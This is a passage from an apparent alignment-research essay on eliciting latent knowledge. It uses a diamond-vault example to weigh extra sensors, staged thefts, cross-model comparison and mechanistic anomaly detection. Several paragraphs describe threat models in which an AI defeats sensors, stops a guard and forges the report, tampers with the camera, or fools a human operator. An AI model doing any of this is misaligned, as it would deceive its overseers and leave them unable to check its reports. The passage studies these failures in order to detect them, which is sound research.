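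Methods that use no labels can identify the wrong variable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of them on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points.

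These methods search for whatever stands out most in a model's activations, not for what lasts longest, so their failures are only indirect evidence about the proposal. But they show that we can't assume a definition without labels will lead to the truth. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

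### What would separate them?

We could add more instruments, such as a scale under the pedestal. This helps only if at least one reading differs between a safe diamond and a stolen one for long enough to detect, and the AI can't control that reading. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are a sensible precaution but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. A guard who goes to look is also a kind of sensor, and an AI could stop the guard and forge the report.

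The diamond has a 99.3% chance of surviving any given week, so we can treat its presence as an approximate invariant over that period. But a person's belief about the diamond is at least as stable, so we need a second test to distinguish the two. One possible test is to ask what would change each variable. For example, covering the lens changes what a person believes without moving the diamond. Abram Demski won one of ARC's prizes for a related proposal to alter the predictor's state and observe how the reporter's other answers change. This test works only if the predictor responds to the alteration as the world would.

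We could also look for variables that several independently trained models share. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that modern networks largely converge on the same internal representations. Comparing models could remove accidents of one model's memory, such as the pigeons. But models that learn from human writing would all benefit from representing human beliefs, and models that learn from the same camera all lack the information it misses. Agreement would be better evidence if one model had learned from the camera and another from the scale, and neither from people's judgments, but this again requires more instruments.

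Labels could help if they came from cases that fool people. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, stage thefts that other people don't notice, and then label what happened. With a short list of candidate variables, a single staged theft could rule out "the watcher believes the diamond is there", but not "the operator believes the diamond is there", because the operator knows about the theft. An AI might later fool the operator too, by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows.

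The Alignment Research Center's later approach looks for the cause of a lasting regularity. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason that the predicted video shows a diamond, then checking whether the same reason applies to a new case. The explanation must be specific enough to rule out tampering, because "the camera receives an image of a diamond" would apply equally well if the camera were shown a picture of one.

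Researchers have tried a simpler version on the models with Alice and Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes detectors that learn what is normal from easy, correctly labelled examples and flag unusual ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that such detectors work well on some tasks but not on all.

Explaining a large network in enough detail is much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

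### Knowledge that stays the same

The proposal is more promising for questions whose answers don't change. A model that had watched many vaults could learn how often thieves strike and how often they leave a picture. In our example, the fraction of cameras that still show a diamond after n days is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ.

The level at which this settles and how fast it gets there are lasting features of the record. But we would see the same curve if thieves never used pictures and half the vaults were impossible to rob. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to open a random sample of vaults. Then the proportion of pictures becomes a long-run frequency like any other.

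We can also use such permanent facts to estimate a passing state. If a camera still shows a diamond after 693 days, the chance that the diamond is real is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%. This estimate is a useful warning, but it leaves out anything the predictor knows about this particular vault, such as the van.

Types are another plausible target. A model that reads medical scans might distinguish two forms of a disease that doctors consider a single condition. If each patient has the same form for life, every scan provides evidence about that form, and the form belongs to the component of the patient's record. The human simulator is less of a problem here because people have no belief about the distinction for it to imitate. Doctors could test the distinction by checking whether the two groups of patients respond differently to treatment.

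The same goes for lasting regularities, such as a flaw in every lock of a certain make. A model could learn of the flaw from many vaults, and we could check its answer by trying to open one of the locks.
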